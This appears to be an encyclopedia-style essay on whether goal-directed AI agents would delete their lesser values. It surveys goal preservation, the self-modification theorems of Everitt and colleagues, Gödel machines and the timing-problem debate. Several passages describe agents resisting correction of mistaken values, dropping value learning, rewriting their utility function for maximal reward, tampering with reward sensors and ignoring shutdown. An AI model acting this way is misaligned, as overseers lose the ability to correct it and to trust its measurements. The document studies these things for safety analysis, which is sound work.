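# Whether goal-directed agents would cut their own lesser values: self-modification, scarce resources and goal preservation

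## What an agent can change about itself, and what makes a value secondary

In the theory of artificial intelligence, self-modification is an agent's change to its own hardware or software, the rule by which it picks actions, or the goal it pursues. The agent may rewrite itself or build a successor that differs from it. Much of the discussion starts from Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model and improve their own operation unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expected these improvements to include cutting waste in energy, storage and time. A component that uses many resources and contributes little is an obvious first candidate for cutting.

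It is less obvious whether an agent would cut only components. Most people, and many imaginable machines, want some things less than others. A lesser want takes up energy and memory that could go to the main one, and it seems that an agent able to edit itself could remove the lesser want. People disagree about this partly because "lesser" has at least four meanings and an agent could edit at least three different things about itself.

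### Agents, policies and utility functions

The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors. One example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the square under it is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. This rule is a policy because it determines the agent's next action for everything the agent might have observed so far. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) represents a policy as a function from histories to actions, where a history is the sequence of all the agent's past actions and sensor inputs.

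A policy is abstract, so something has to carry it out. An engineer could store the vacuum cleaner's policy as a long table, with a row for every possible sequence of observations, or as a three-line program, and the behaviour would be the same. The chapter uses "architecture" only for the physical device that runs the program. Writers on self-modification tend to use the word more broadly, for everything that computes the policy, both hardware and software. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and alter their "cognitive architecture".

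A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing machine with checkers added as a second goal. To choose each action, the machine needs a utility function that specifies how much a game of chess is worth relative to a game of checkers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total, its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues treat a whole future as the outcome. They give each time step a utility between 0 and 1 and add these utilities with a discount, u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later steps.

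*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic theorem, under which multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to each, leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. Only the ratios between differences in utility matter. An agent also does not need to store a utility function. The vacuum cleaner stores none, though an observer can describe it as maximising one. This matters for self-modification because an agent can delete a clause from its utility function only if it stores that clause.

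An invented example will serve from here on. An undersea station mainly wants to map the seabed, and it also wants a nearby reef to live. To say that it "wants" these things means only that its utility function gives higher numbers to futures that contain them. The station has 100 units of energy to spend. Three of its parts use energy without directly adding a line to the map:

- a reef-care module, which watches the reef and clears silt from it;
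- an exploration routine, which now and then sends the survey craft off its planned track in case there is something better to find;
- a duplicate memory, which holds a second copy of the station's data and programs in case the first suffers damage.

When all goes well, mapping contributes 90 points of utility and the reef contributes 10. Utility and energy are measured on separate scales. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about any real machine.

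### Three targets of self-modification

The station could change how it computes, for example by replacing a slow sonar program with a faster one that gives the same results. *Intelligent Agents* gives a similar example, in which pocket calculators replaced printed tables of square roots with a five-line program. Everitt and colleagues mention such changes as possibly beneficial, because they save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same. Erasing the duplicate memory is also a change of architecture, but a riskier one, because the station's behaviour stays the same only until the first copy fails.

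The station could change how it acts, for instance by permanently dropping the exploration routine. In Everitt and colleagues' formal model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. An agent that always chooses its current policy as the next one modifies nothing. Ordinary learning does not count as a change of policy in this model. Q-learning, a standard method for revising estimates of which action works best, follows a single policy throughout, because that policy already includes how to respond to experience. If the station learns that the reef does better with less frequent cleaning and so cleans it less, it is still following the same policy.

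An agent could also change what it wants. The model is the same except that the second part of the action specifies the next utility function. A station that removed the reef from its utility function would from then on choose its actions by the map alone. An agent that judges this change by its *present* utility function has a reason to refuse it. This argument is known as goal preservation.

An outside observer may not be able to tell these changes apart. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility to doing what the policy prescribes and none to anything else. So a change in behavior never proves that the utility function has changed. If the station stops tending the reef, it may have dismantled the module, adopted a policy that never sends power there, or removed the reef from its utility function. In the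 first two cases, the utility function still assigns a higher number to a future with a living reef, but the station does not act to bring that future about.

### Four meanings of "secondary"

Philosophers separate what is good for its own sake from what is good for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference with a chain of questions. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and if we keep asking why that is good, we eventually have to answer that it just is. We can ask the same questions about what an agent wants. The station wants energy to run its sonar, wants the sonar to make a map, and wants the map for its own sake. The map is a final value, while energy and sonar are instrumental values, which the station wants only as means.

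A final value in this sense need not be worth anything to anyone else. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose one fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. "Final" is also a safer word than "intrinsic", which many writers use for the same idea. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes a proposal to separate the two terms, under which a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. The station might want this reef for its own sake because it is the last one on that coast. Being the last depends on the other reefs, so the reef's value would be final but not intrinsic.

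People call a value "secondary" when it is purely instrumental, which is the easy case. A different station might want only the map and tend the reef because the reef calms the currents that blur its sonar. If engineers then build a breakwater that calms the currents instead, the reef no longer contributes to the map. The reef never had any utility of its own, so the station can drop it without loss by its own standards. Bostrom notes in a parenthesis that the argument for goal preservation covers only final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. The station can still be wrong about the facts. If the breakwater collapses the following winter, the station will have lost mapping points through a mistake about means, though its ends never changed.

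In the original example, the reef is a final value with a small weight. Total utility is the sum of up to 90 points for mapping and up to 10 for the reef, so the station can trade one against the other. It would let the whole reef die for a gain of 11 mapping points but not for 9. Despite the reef's small weight, the station would still save it late in the survey, when the remaining energy could otherwise add only 2 points to the map.

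A final value can also rank lexically below another, which means that any gain in the higher value, however small, outweighs every gain in the lower one. Knutsson gives the example of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) models decisions about cancer treatment and organ transplants in this way, with a lower objective that matters only when the decision-maker is indifferent on the higher ones.

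No single number per outcome can express such a ranking. However heavily the station weights the map, a living reef will outweigh some small enough improvement in it. The station needs an ordered pair of numbers, with mapping first. It compares the first entries and looks at the second only if they are equal, so (90, 0) beats (89.99, 10). Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to one axiom of expected utility theory, continuity. Continuity requires that when an agent ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain.

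Suppose the station's best outcome is a full map and a living reef, the middle one is a full map and a dead reef, and the worst is neither a map nor a living reef. If the station weights its two values, these outcomes are worth 100, 90 and 0, and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst is worth exactly as much as the middle outcome. The station would therefore accept up to a 10% risk of losing everything to save its reef. If mapping has lexical priority, the station would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk, because that lowers the expected mapping score below 90. At zero risk, it strictly prefers the living reef. No gamble between the best and worst outcomes is therefore exactly as good as the middle one, so continuity fails. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent which gives up continuity and keeps the other axioms can still maximise expected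 utility, with utility expressed as an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number.

Under strict lexical priority, the reef rarely affects the choice, because it matters only when policies tie exactly on mapping. Designers can soften this with a tolerance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a procedure that starts with all policies, keeps those whose score on the first objective is within a set slack of the best, and then chooses among these by the next objective. If the best policy earns 90 mapping points and the slack is 1, the station keeps every policy that earns at least 89 and takes the one that is best for the reef.

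Finally, a value can be secondary because it rarely applies. Suppose the reef looks after itself unless a warm current arrives, the chance of one is 1%, and the station's care would then make a difference of 10 points. The expected contribution is 0.1 points. Even if the weight were a hundred times larger, making the difference 1,000 points, the expected contribution would be only 10. Such a value may matter more than anything else on the rare occasion when it applies. Bostrom says that an agent has an instrumental reason to discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. Omohundro had also allowed for this case in his talk, but thought it "probably not so likely".

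These last three are the disputed cases. Each is a final value, so giving it up is a loss by the agent's present preferences and makes sense only if it frees something worth more. How much more depends on the sense of "secondary". The station would give up the small-weight reef value for any gain over 10 mapping points, the rarely threatened one, at its original weight, for any gain over 0.1, and the lower-ranked one for any mapping gain at all. These low thresholds can be cited to argue that agents would cut their lesser values. The natural reply is that giving up the value gains less than it seems to, because the reef-care module uses most of the energy. The station can switch off the module and still want the reef to live, which takes only a few bytes of storage.

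### Five ways to lose a value

In starvation, the reef stays in the station's utility function but receives no energy. In deletion, the station deliberately removes the reef from that function. In selection, which acts on many stations, those that care for reefs lose out to those that do not, until only the second kind is left. In drift, the station loses the value through unintended errors, for instance over a long series of rewrites. In absorption, the station reinterprets the living reef as a means to some more general value, or as a case of it, and no longer values the reef independently.

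A larger energy budget would help distinguish some of these cases. A station that had starved its reef would start tending it again, but after deletion or drift it would have no reason to. Selection can occur without any single station changing its values. Absorption may be the hardest to notice, because conduct can stay the same for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes a human parallel in utilitarians who hold that happiness is the only value, and so must treat friendship and knowledge as valuable only so far as they contribute to it. Someone who adopted that view might keep every friend they had. Similarly, a station that had come to want a healthy ocean in general might tend its reef for years, until the ocean would do better without it.

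## Why a rational agent would keep its final values, lesser ones included

Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system would try to preserve its utility function, and Bostrom restated the argument in 2012. An agent is more likely to bring about what it wants now if it still wants it later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. If this is right, a rational agent would normally refuse to delete a final value. For the undersea station, the argument has four premises:

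1. The station picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the utility function it has at that moment.
2. Rewriting that function is one of the actions open to it.
3. After a rewrite, the station will pick its actions by the new function.
4. By the standard of the old function, a station that follows the new one will do no better than a station that follows the old one, and will usually do worse.

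A rewrite therefore never scores higher than leaving the function alone, and it usually scores lower.

The fourth premise follows from arithmetic. Let U(π) be the expected utility of a policy π under the old function, and let π_old be the policy that maximizes U. A new function leads the station to some other policy, π_new. No policy has a higher U than π_old, so π_new can at best equal it: U(π_new) ≤ U(π_old).

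The argument does not require the station to be attached to its own goals, and its utility function assigns no value to having that function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation and self-improvement as two means by which almost any agent could make achieving its end goal more likely. Bostrom considers goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, provided the other copies pursue the same goals. But preserving a goal can hinder an agent more than it helps, and Bostrom recognises several exceptions, including one for the resources needed to store a value.

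### Why a small weight makes no difference

Suppose the station has two ways to finish its survey. If it tends the reef, it expects 84 points from the map and 10 from the reef, for a total of 94. If it uses the same energy for mapping, it expects 88 points from the map and none from the reef. With its present utility function, it will tend the reef. A successor without the reef in its utility function would compare only 84 with 88 and let the reef die. By its present utility function, the station therefore expects 88 points if it becomes that successor and 94 if it stays as it is.

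Now suppose that tending the reef reduces the mapping score by 12 points instead of 4. The totals are 76 + 10 = 86 with reef care and 88 without, so both the successor and the present station would stop tending the reef. The station gains nothing from deletion, because it can collect the 88 points with its utility function intact. Deletion could also lose something later. If the water cleared and reef care again took fewer points from mapping, only the present station would resume it.

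The same reasoning works for any weight. Suppose the station's utility is m + w·r, where m is the mapping score, r runs from 0 for a dead reef to 1 for a thriving one, and w is the reef's weight, here 10. A successor that cares only about m will do at least as well on m as the present station would. So if the present station deletes the reef from its values, it loses somewhere between nothing and w times the difference in r, which is at most 10 points. Deletion never brings a gain in this calculation, however small w is, but the reason against it weakens as w shrinks. In the case where only a rare warm current threatens the reef, the expected loss is at most 0.1 points.

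A similar argument applies to a lexically lower value. Suppose mapping always comes first and the station removes the reef from its ranking. Its successor will then choose arbitrarily among policies that tie on mapping, and it may choose one that kills the reef. The present station ranks (90, 10) above (90, 0), so it has a reason to keep the reef in its ranking and, so far, no reason to remove it.

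*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in the related argument for self-preservation. Agents can have several final goals, and what serves one of them need not serve the whole set. Whether it does depends on the goals and their weights. The argument for goal preservation would have the same gap if we made it one goal at a time. In the first example, keeping the reef in the utility function serves the reef but lowers the map's score by 4 points, so if the station considered only the map, it should delete the reef from the function. The argument works only because the station compares totals, and the reef counts toward the total until the station deletes it.

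### Three ways to value the future

An agent might not compare totals in this way. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action also picks the agent's next policy or utility function, so the agent can modify itself in any way at any step. Whether it does depends on how it scores the future, and the paper compares three rules for doing so.

Let u₁ be the utility function the agent starts with, u₂ the one it adopts for the next step, and so on, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the history after one, two and three steps. A *hedonistic* agent scores each stage of the future by the utility function it will have by then:

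u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

A *realistic* agent scores every stage by the function it has now:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The realistic agent also predicts its later actions correctly, based on the policy it will be following at the time. An *ignorant* agent uses the same sum but predicts that its present policy will choose all its later actions, even if it modifies itself in the meantime.

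Everitt and colleagues illustrate the rules with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether someone has just won. Its utility is the reward. The agent discovers that a bug in the interface lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. Let γ be 0.9, so that a steady utility of x per step is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, in total. Suppose good chess yields an average utility of 0.6 per step, and an agent with no interest in its moves gets 0.1. The agent can then compare the two options, ignoring the one move it spends typing the command.

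| Rule | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of replacing it with a constant 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects to be perfectly satisfied after the change. The ignorant agent scores the future by chess rewards but wrongly expects to keep playing well, so it expects the change to make no difference. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, and it judges the lost games by its current values.

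Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each rule. Theorem 14 covers hedonistic agents. Let u′ be the function that gives 1 to every history, and let π′ be a policy that adopts u′ at every step. Then for every policy π and every history h,

V_he(π, h) ≤ V_he(π′, h),

where V_he is value by the hedonistic rule. The proof is short. No step can have a utility above 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy π′ earns exactly this amount, whatever it does in the world. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, the result is an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its score. In a milder case, the agent does not mind whether anyone shuts it down.

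A hedonistic station might delete any value that is hard to satisfy, whatever its rank. Suppose its only possible edit is to delete one of its two values and rescale the other so that it can earn up to 100 points. If the map is at 95% of its potential and the reef at 40%, the station scores 85.5 + 4 = 89.5. It would score 95 without the reef, so it deletes the reef. If the map is at 40% and the reef at 95%, the station scores 36 + 9.5 = 45.5. It would score 95 without the map, so it deletes the map, even though that is its main goal.

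Theorem 15 concerns ignorant agents. Take two policies, π and π̃, that behave identically except that they install different successors after some history h. By the ignorant rule they have the same value:

V_ig(π̃, h) = V_ig(π, h).

An agent that doesn't know its actions can change itself is indifferent to self-modification, and it may seriously harm itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. They expect this ignorance in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

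Theorem 16 concerns realistic agents, and it is the formal version of Omohundro's claim. Suppose that the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic rule, and let π_t be whatever policy the agent has turned itself into by step t. Then at every step, and for every sequence of observations the agent might receive along the way,

Q_re(h, π_t(h)) = Q_re(h, π₁(h)),

where Q_re(h, a) is the value, by the original function u₁, of taking action a after history h. In other words, the modified agent's action is always as good by the original standard as the action the original agent would have taken.

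The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent is still acting optimally at step t and considers a successor that would act badly after some observation. In this model the agent's beliefs give every observation a probability above zero, so the successor's bad action makes the expected total lower, if only slightly, than keeping π₁ would. An agent that acts optimally will not choose that successor. The policy at step t + 1 is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

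Theorem 16 applies even to values that rarely matter. If a warm current has even a one-in-a-million chance of arriving, and the reef clause would then change what the station does for the better, a successor without the clause scores strictly lower, so the theorem rules it out. The theorem does allow changes that would not affect anything the agent might actually do. A participant in Southan's LessWrong discussion of the timing problem gave the example of an agent that aims to make paperclips without killing anyone and plans only two steps ahead, first collecting materials and then making the paperclips. If no action available at the second step would produce more paperclips by killing someone, the agent can delete the prohibition on killing during the first step and lose nothing, because that final value can no longer affect anything within its short horizon.

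Hibbard (2012) had earlier proved a result similar to Theorem 16 in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He also modelled an agent that picks its action and its next policy together, and he scored both with an unchanging utility function. His Proposition 4 states that the optimal agent always picks itself as its successor. The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better, it would have to be better after at least one observation, but the optimal agent would already have made the better choice there. Hibbard notes that the result agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

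But Hibbard assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, arguing that it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. This settles every tie in favour of staying the same, so Proposition 4 shows only that *an* optimal policy exists which never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, and they prove that *every* optimal policy makes only harmless changes. They also point out that Hibbard's statement holds even for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees only ties between modifications, so Hibbard's rule would keep it unmodified too. Theorem 16 distinguishes an agent that is safe because it understands what a modification would do from one that is safe only because of a tie-breaking rule.

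### What the argument assumes

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, as measured by their original utility function, since the realistic rule is to maximize expected utility under that function. Much therefore depends on when an agent would follow that rule.

The argument that a rational agent would keep its final values assumes that the agent foresees how a modification will change its later behaviour and judges the consequences by its current utility function. An ignorant agent fails the first condition and a hedonistic agent the second. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on the philosopher Totschnig's work, includes both conditions in its version of the argument, which requires an agent that is fixated on maximising its utility function and intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function.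 Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, which real systems only approximate.

The utility function must also not reward or punish modification itself. Everitt and colleagues call such a function modification-independent. It assigns the same utility to two histories that differ only in what the agent did to itself. An agent that valued becoming more compassionate as an end in itself would violate this condition, and it might willingly rewrite its goals. A designer could also try to break the condition in order to prevent changes, by penalizing the agent for every change to itself. Everitt and colleagues consider this penalty unnecessary, given Theorem 16, and awkward, because it would also discourage useful changes such as faster code.

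They make the same assumption about the world, that what the agent observes next depends on its outward actions and not on its modifications. This is the model's most important simplification for the question of lesser values, because it means that deleting the reef clause frees no memory, saves no energy and doesn't change how anyone treats the station. The theorem therefore shows that a realistic agent has no reason to delete a value when deletion has no side benefits, but it can't show how large a side benefit the agent would turn down. Hibbard's framework has a similar limit because, as he notes, it leaves out the agent's physical implementation.

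The argument applies to mistaken values as well as good ones. Suppose the station's engineers meant to give the reef 50 points and typed 10. The station would count the correction as a loss under its present function, so it would have a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents. They also expect problems with agents designed to learn their utility function gradually. Such an agent will want to modify itself to stop learning if it judges the future by the function it starts with.

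The agent also preserves its utility function only as written. The chess agent's function is "utility equals reward", and a realistic agent will not change that, but it may still tamper with the chess program to get rewards for lost games. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that Theorem 16 does not exclude this. Similarly, if the station's function measured the reef by the reading of a single camera, the station could keep its reef value unchanged, put a photograph of a healthy reef in front of the camera, and let the reef die.

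### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want a conclusion that holds for agents with almost any goals. But Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal does not itself violate means-rationality, because the agent can pursue the goal as well as anyone could until the change, and no longer has that goal afterwards.

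The LessWrong discussion includes a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She does not press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not irrational at any time.

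Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so is usually rational. The paper claims only that an agent that abandoned its goals would not be making a mistake about means. It does not predict that AI systems will do this. Southan has also said that timing is not the real issue and that the argument's name is left over from an earlier version.

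The critic who retold Marian's story replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure that one will later lack the means to one's goal. They make an exception when the means is having the goal itself, because the resulting failure can only come once the agent no longer has the goal. The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means, not in failing to achieve the goal, and that Marian fails to take them on the first day.

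A principle from the philosopher John Broome partly supports the critic. In the version given in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, rationality requires a person to intend a means whenever she intends the end, believes the end will not come about without the means, and believes the means will not come about unless she intends it at that time. Marian meets all three conditions on the first day. She intends a blue wall, believes there will be none unless she presses the button, and believes she will not press it unless she intends to. So on the first day she ought to intend to press it, whatever happens on the second day.

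But Broome's principle forbids only a combination of attitudes, and Marian can avoid that combination either by intending to press the button or by immediately ceasing to want a blue wall. The principle therefore forbids an agent to go on wanting the wall to be blue all day while letting the want lapse overnight, but allows the agent to give up the goal at once. To that extent Southan and colleagues have found a real gap, since principles about the coherence of intentions do not forbid an agent to drop an end.

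An agent that maximises expected utility by the realistic rule cannot escape in this way, because dropping the end is one of the options it scores. Another participant in the discussion gave an example in which two actions each produce ten paperclips today, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. If the agent counts only today's paperclips, the actions tie. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it rejects the action that changes its goal. The participant concluded that Southan and colleagues must be assuming an agent that either ignores the future or judges it by its later goals.

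Southan denied assuming either. He suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard the failure of that goal as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has the goal. This amounts to a fourth scoring rule, under which the agent always scores by u₁ but counts only the steps at which it still has u₁.

Under the fourth rule, whether the station has a reason to keep caring about the reef depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding a constant to every score changes no preferences, so it should not matter whether the station gives a living reef 10 points and a dead one 0, or a living reef 0 and a dead one −10. But on the first scale the station has a reason to keep caring, because dropping the reef gives up a possible 10 points, while on the second it has a reason to stop, because it then avoids a possible loss of 10 points. The realistic rule gives the same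 answer on both scales.

People do have goals like this. Someone who plans to have coffee after lunch usually wants it only if they still feel like it then. Someone who wants their children to do well generally wants this whether or not they will still care in twenty years. If the station's concern for the reef is like the wish for coffee, its utility depends on what it does to its own goals, and Theorem 16 does not apply to it. If the concern is like the parent's, Theorem 16 applies and the timing problem does not affect it. Southan himself thinks that a challenge to the paper should focus on what it is to have a goal. One critic had objected that a goal without a desire to see it achieved would hardly count as a goal in the ordinary sense.

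The answer matters more for lesser values than for main ones. An agent with a single goal has no motive to abandon it, even if it is free to. The station does have a motive to abandon the reef, because that would free energy for mapping. If both of its goals were like the wish for coffee, it could drop the reef on Monday and map more from Tuesday onwards without ever failing to take the means to a goal it had at the time. The comparison of 94 with 88 points would no longer give it a reason not to, since the 10 reef points would count only while it cared about the reef.

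There may be other reasons to expect goals like the parent's. A participant in the discussion thought we are likely to build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible. He added that it is a different and narrower kind of argument than Bostrom's, because it relies on assumptions about which systems people will build, not on instrumental rationality alone.

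### What makes something an instrumental reason

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions another step in Bostrom's argument, from the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent has a reason to do it. Sharadin accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals, but this tells us little until we know what "promotes" means. Sharadin's target is the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, but a theory of promotion would also apply to goal preservation.

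The obvious theory, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, needs a baseline for comparison. Sharadin shows that the standard baselines give wrong answers. One baseline is not performing the action. Suppose that Artie will get a job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and that he will email the dean if he does not email the head. He will then get the job whether or not he emails the head, so on this baseline emailing the head does not promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

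Another answer compares the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Artie now wants tenure. He has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure; a 10% chance of publishing sporadically, which would give him a 75% chance; and a 2% chance of never publishing, which would give him a 0.1% chance. Overall, his chance of tenure is about 91%. If he then publishes sporadically, it falls to 75%, so on this theory sporadic publication works against his goal, even though it is far better for him than not publishing.

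Sharadin's solution is to treat promotion as a comparison between actions. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. On this view, the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete because it omits the alternative action. Sharadin argues that this undermines the case for dangerous convergence, and that switching to the main rival theory of promotion, which is based on fit instead of probability, does not help.

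This demand is easier to meet for goal preservation than for resource acquisition, because the alternative is usually clear. The station compares keeping the reef in its utility function with deleting it. Expected utility theory compares options in just this way and needs no baseline. If we use expected utility instead of the probability of success, to allow for goals that an agent can achieve by degrees, keeping the reef rather than deleting it promotes the station's goals in the first example by 94 − 88 = 6 points. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis, and finds some support for it here, since instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices towards preserving its intrinsic desires even if we select those desires at random. This bias is much weaker than the guarantee in Theorem 16, but it suggests that the result does not depend on a convenient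 choice of goals.

Sharadin's point has more force against Bostrom's stronger conclusion, that an agent has a reason to *prevent* alterations of its final goals. Preventing them can take work. The station might, for example, run a program that checks its utility function for damage. It would then be choosing between protecting a goal and using the energy for something else, rather than between keeping the goal and deleting it. Sharadin argues elsewhere that dangerous convergent reasons, if they exist at all, are probably very weak, and the reason to protect a lesser value can be especially weak. Suppose that each clause of the station's utility function has a 2% chance of accidental erasure, and that checking one clause uses energy worth 1 mapping point. Checking the map clause saves up to 2% of 90, or 1.8 points, so it is worth doing. Checking the reef clause saves at most 0.2 points, so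 the station could rationally leave that clause unchecked even if it would never choose to delete it.

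## Which costly features an agent would cut, and when a value is among them

Theorem 16 shows that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, provided that the changes have no side benefits. In a physical machine they usually have some. Every part of the undersea station takes up energy, memory or time, and if the station removes a part, it can use these for something else. Whether a removal pays depends on three quantities, all in points of the station's present utility function. S is what the freed resources will add elsewhere, K is the cost of making the change, and L is the expected loss from behaving differently afterwards. The station should make the change if

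S > K + L.

L is zero for a faster sonar program that gives the same results. If the program saves energy worth 3 mapping points and takes energy worth 0.5 points to write and test, the station should install it.

### Cutting parts and routines

As Omohundro pointed out in 2013, an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits for the rest of its life, so it should make the improvement early. Suppose the sonar program saves 0.1 points a day, or 3 points over a 30-day survey. With four days left, it would save only 0.4 points, less than the agent would spend on it.

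K can include more than energy. Bostrom counts the effort of learning to use a new technology and fitting it in with existing ones. The loss from a mistake could be far larger. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro warned that a system which subtly altered its goals while improving itself might behave very badly, by its present standards, throughout its future. Omohundro (2024), a Polish reprint of the 2008 paper, calls this catastrophic from the system's present point of view, and therefore a reason to study a change closely before making it. If a software rewrite has a 1% chance of ruining a survey worth 94 points, that risk alone adds 0.94 to K.

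L can be large even for a part that seems to do nothing. The station's duplicate memory contributes no points unless the first copy fails. Suppose the energy it uses would add 2 points if spent on mapping, and that without the duplicate, a failure of the first copy would lose all 94 points. If the chance of failure is 5%, erasing the duplicate means an expected loss of 4.7 points, so the station should keep it. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 0.94 points, so the station should erase it.

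Often the best change is to shrink a part rather than remove it. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should divide its resources so that a little more of them would add the same expected utility in every subsystem. Suppose the first unit of energy for reef care adds 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1, while each further unit for mapping adds 1.5. The station should then give reef care two units. An agent that compared only totals might scrap the reef-care module because it contributes much less than the sonar. It would give up 5 points from reef care to gain 3 from mapping, a net loss of 2.

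Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, made a strict version of the cost-saving rule part of a machine's design. The machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever it knows about its environment, its utility function u, and what each computing step costs. The proof searcher looks for pairs, each consisting of a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

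u(rewrite now) > u(carry on unchanged).

If the machine carries on unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so making a rewrite now has to be better than continuing to search. The machine does not need to calculate the exact utility of either option, only to prove which is higher. In Schmidhuber's example, it may easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time needed to install the change, because that time is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime.

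The machine must prove that a change is an improvement before making it, so it passes up any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time to look for proofs. It may therefore keep parts that use more resources than their contribution justifies.

Schmidhuber allows the machine to change even its utility function, if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. A station built this way could replace itself with a successor indifferent to the reef only if it proved that doing so would be better by its present standards, including the effects of any further changes the successor might make to itself. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts a rewrite if it is provably no worse, which would let the station delete a clause it had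 proved irrelevant even if the deletion saved nothing.

Under either version, a machine can rationally remove its own intelligence. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. Bostrom gives the biological example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. The cut makes sense because the attachment is permanent. If storms often tore sea squirts off their rocks, L would be higher and the brain might be worth the energy it uses.

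### Cutting exploration and value learning

L is only the loss that the agent expects, and some routines exist to correct its expectations. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem for exploration. An agent that always does what it currently thinks best may never discover that it is wrong about the world, so designers sometimes make it act randomly now and then. But random actions usually lower expected utility as the agent calculates it, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

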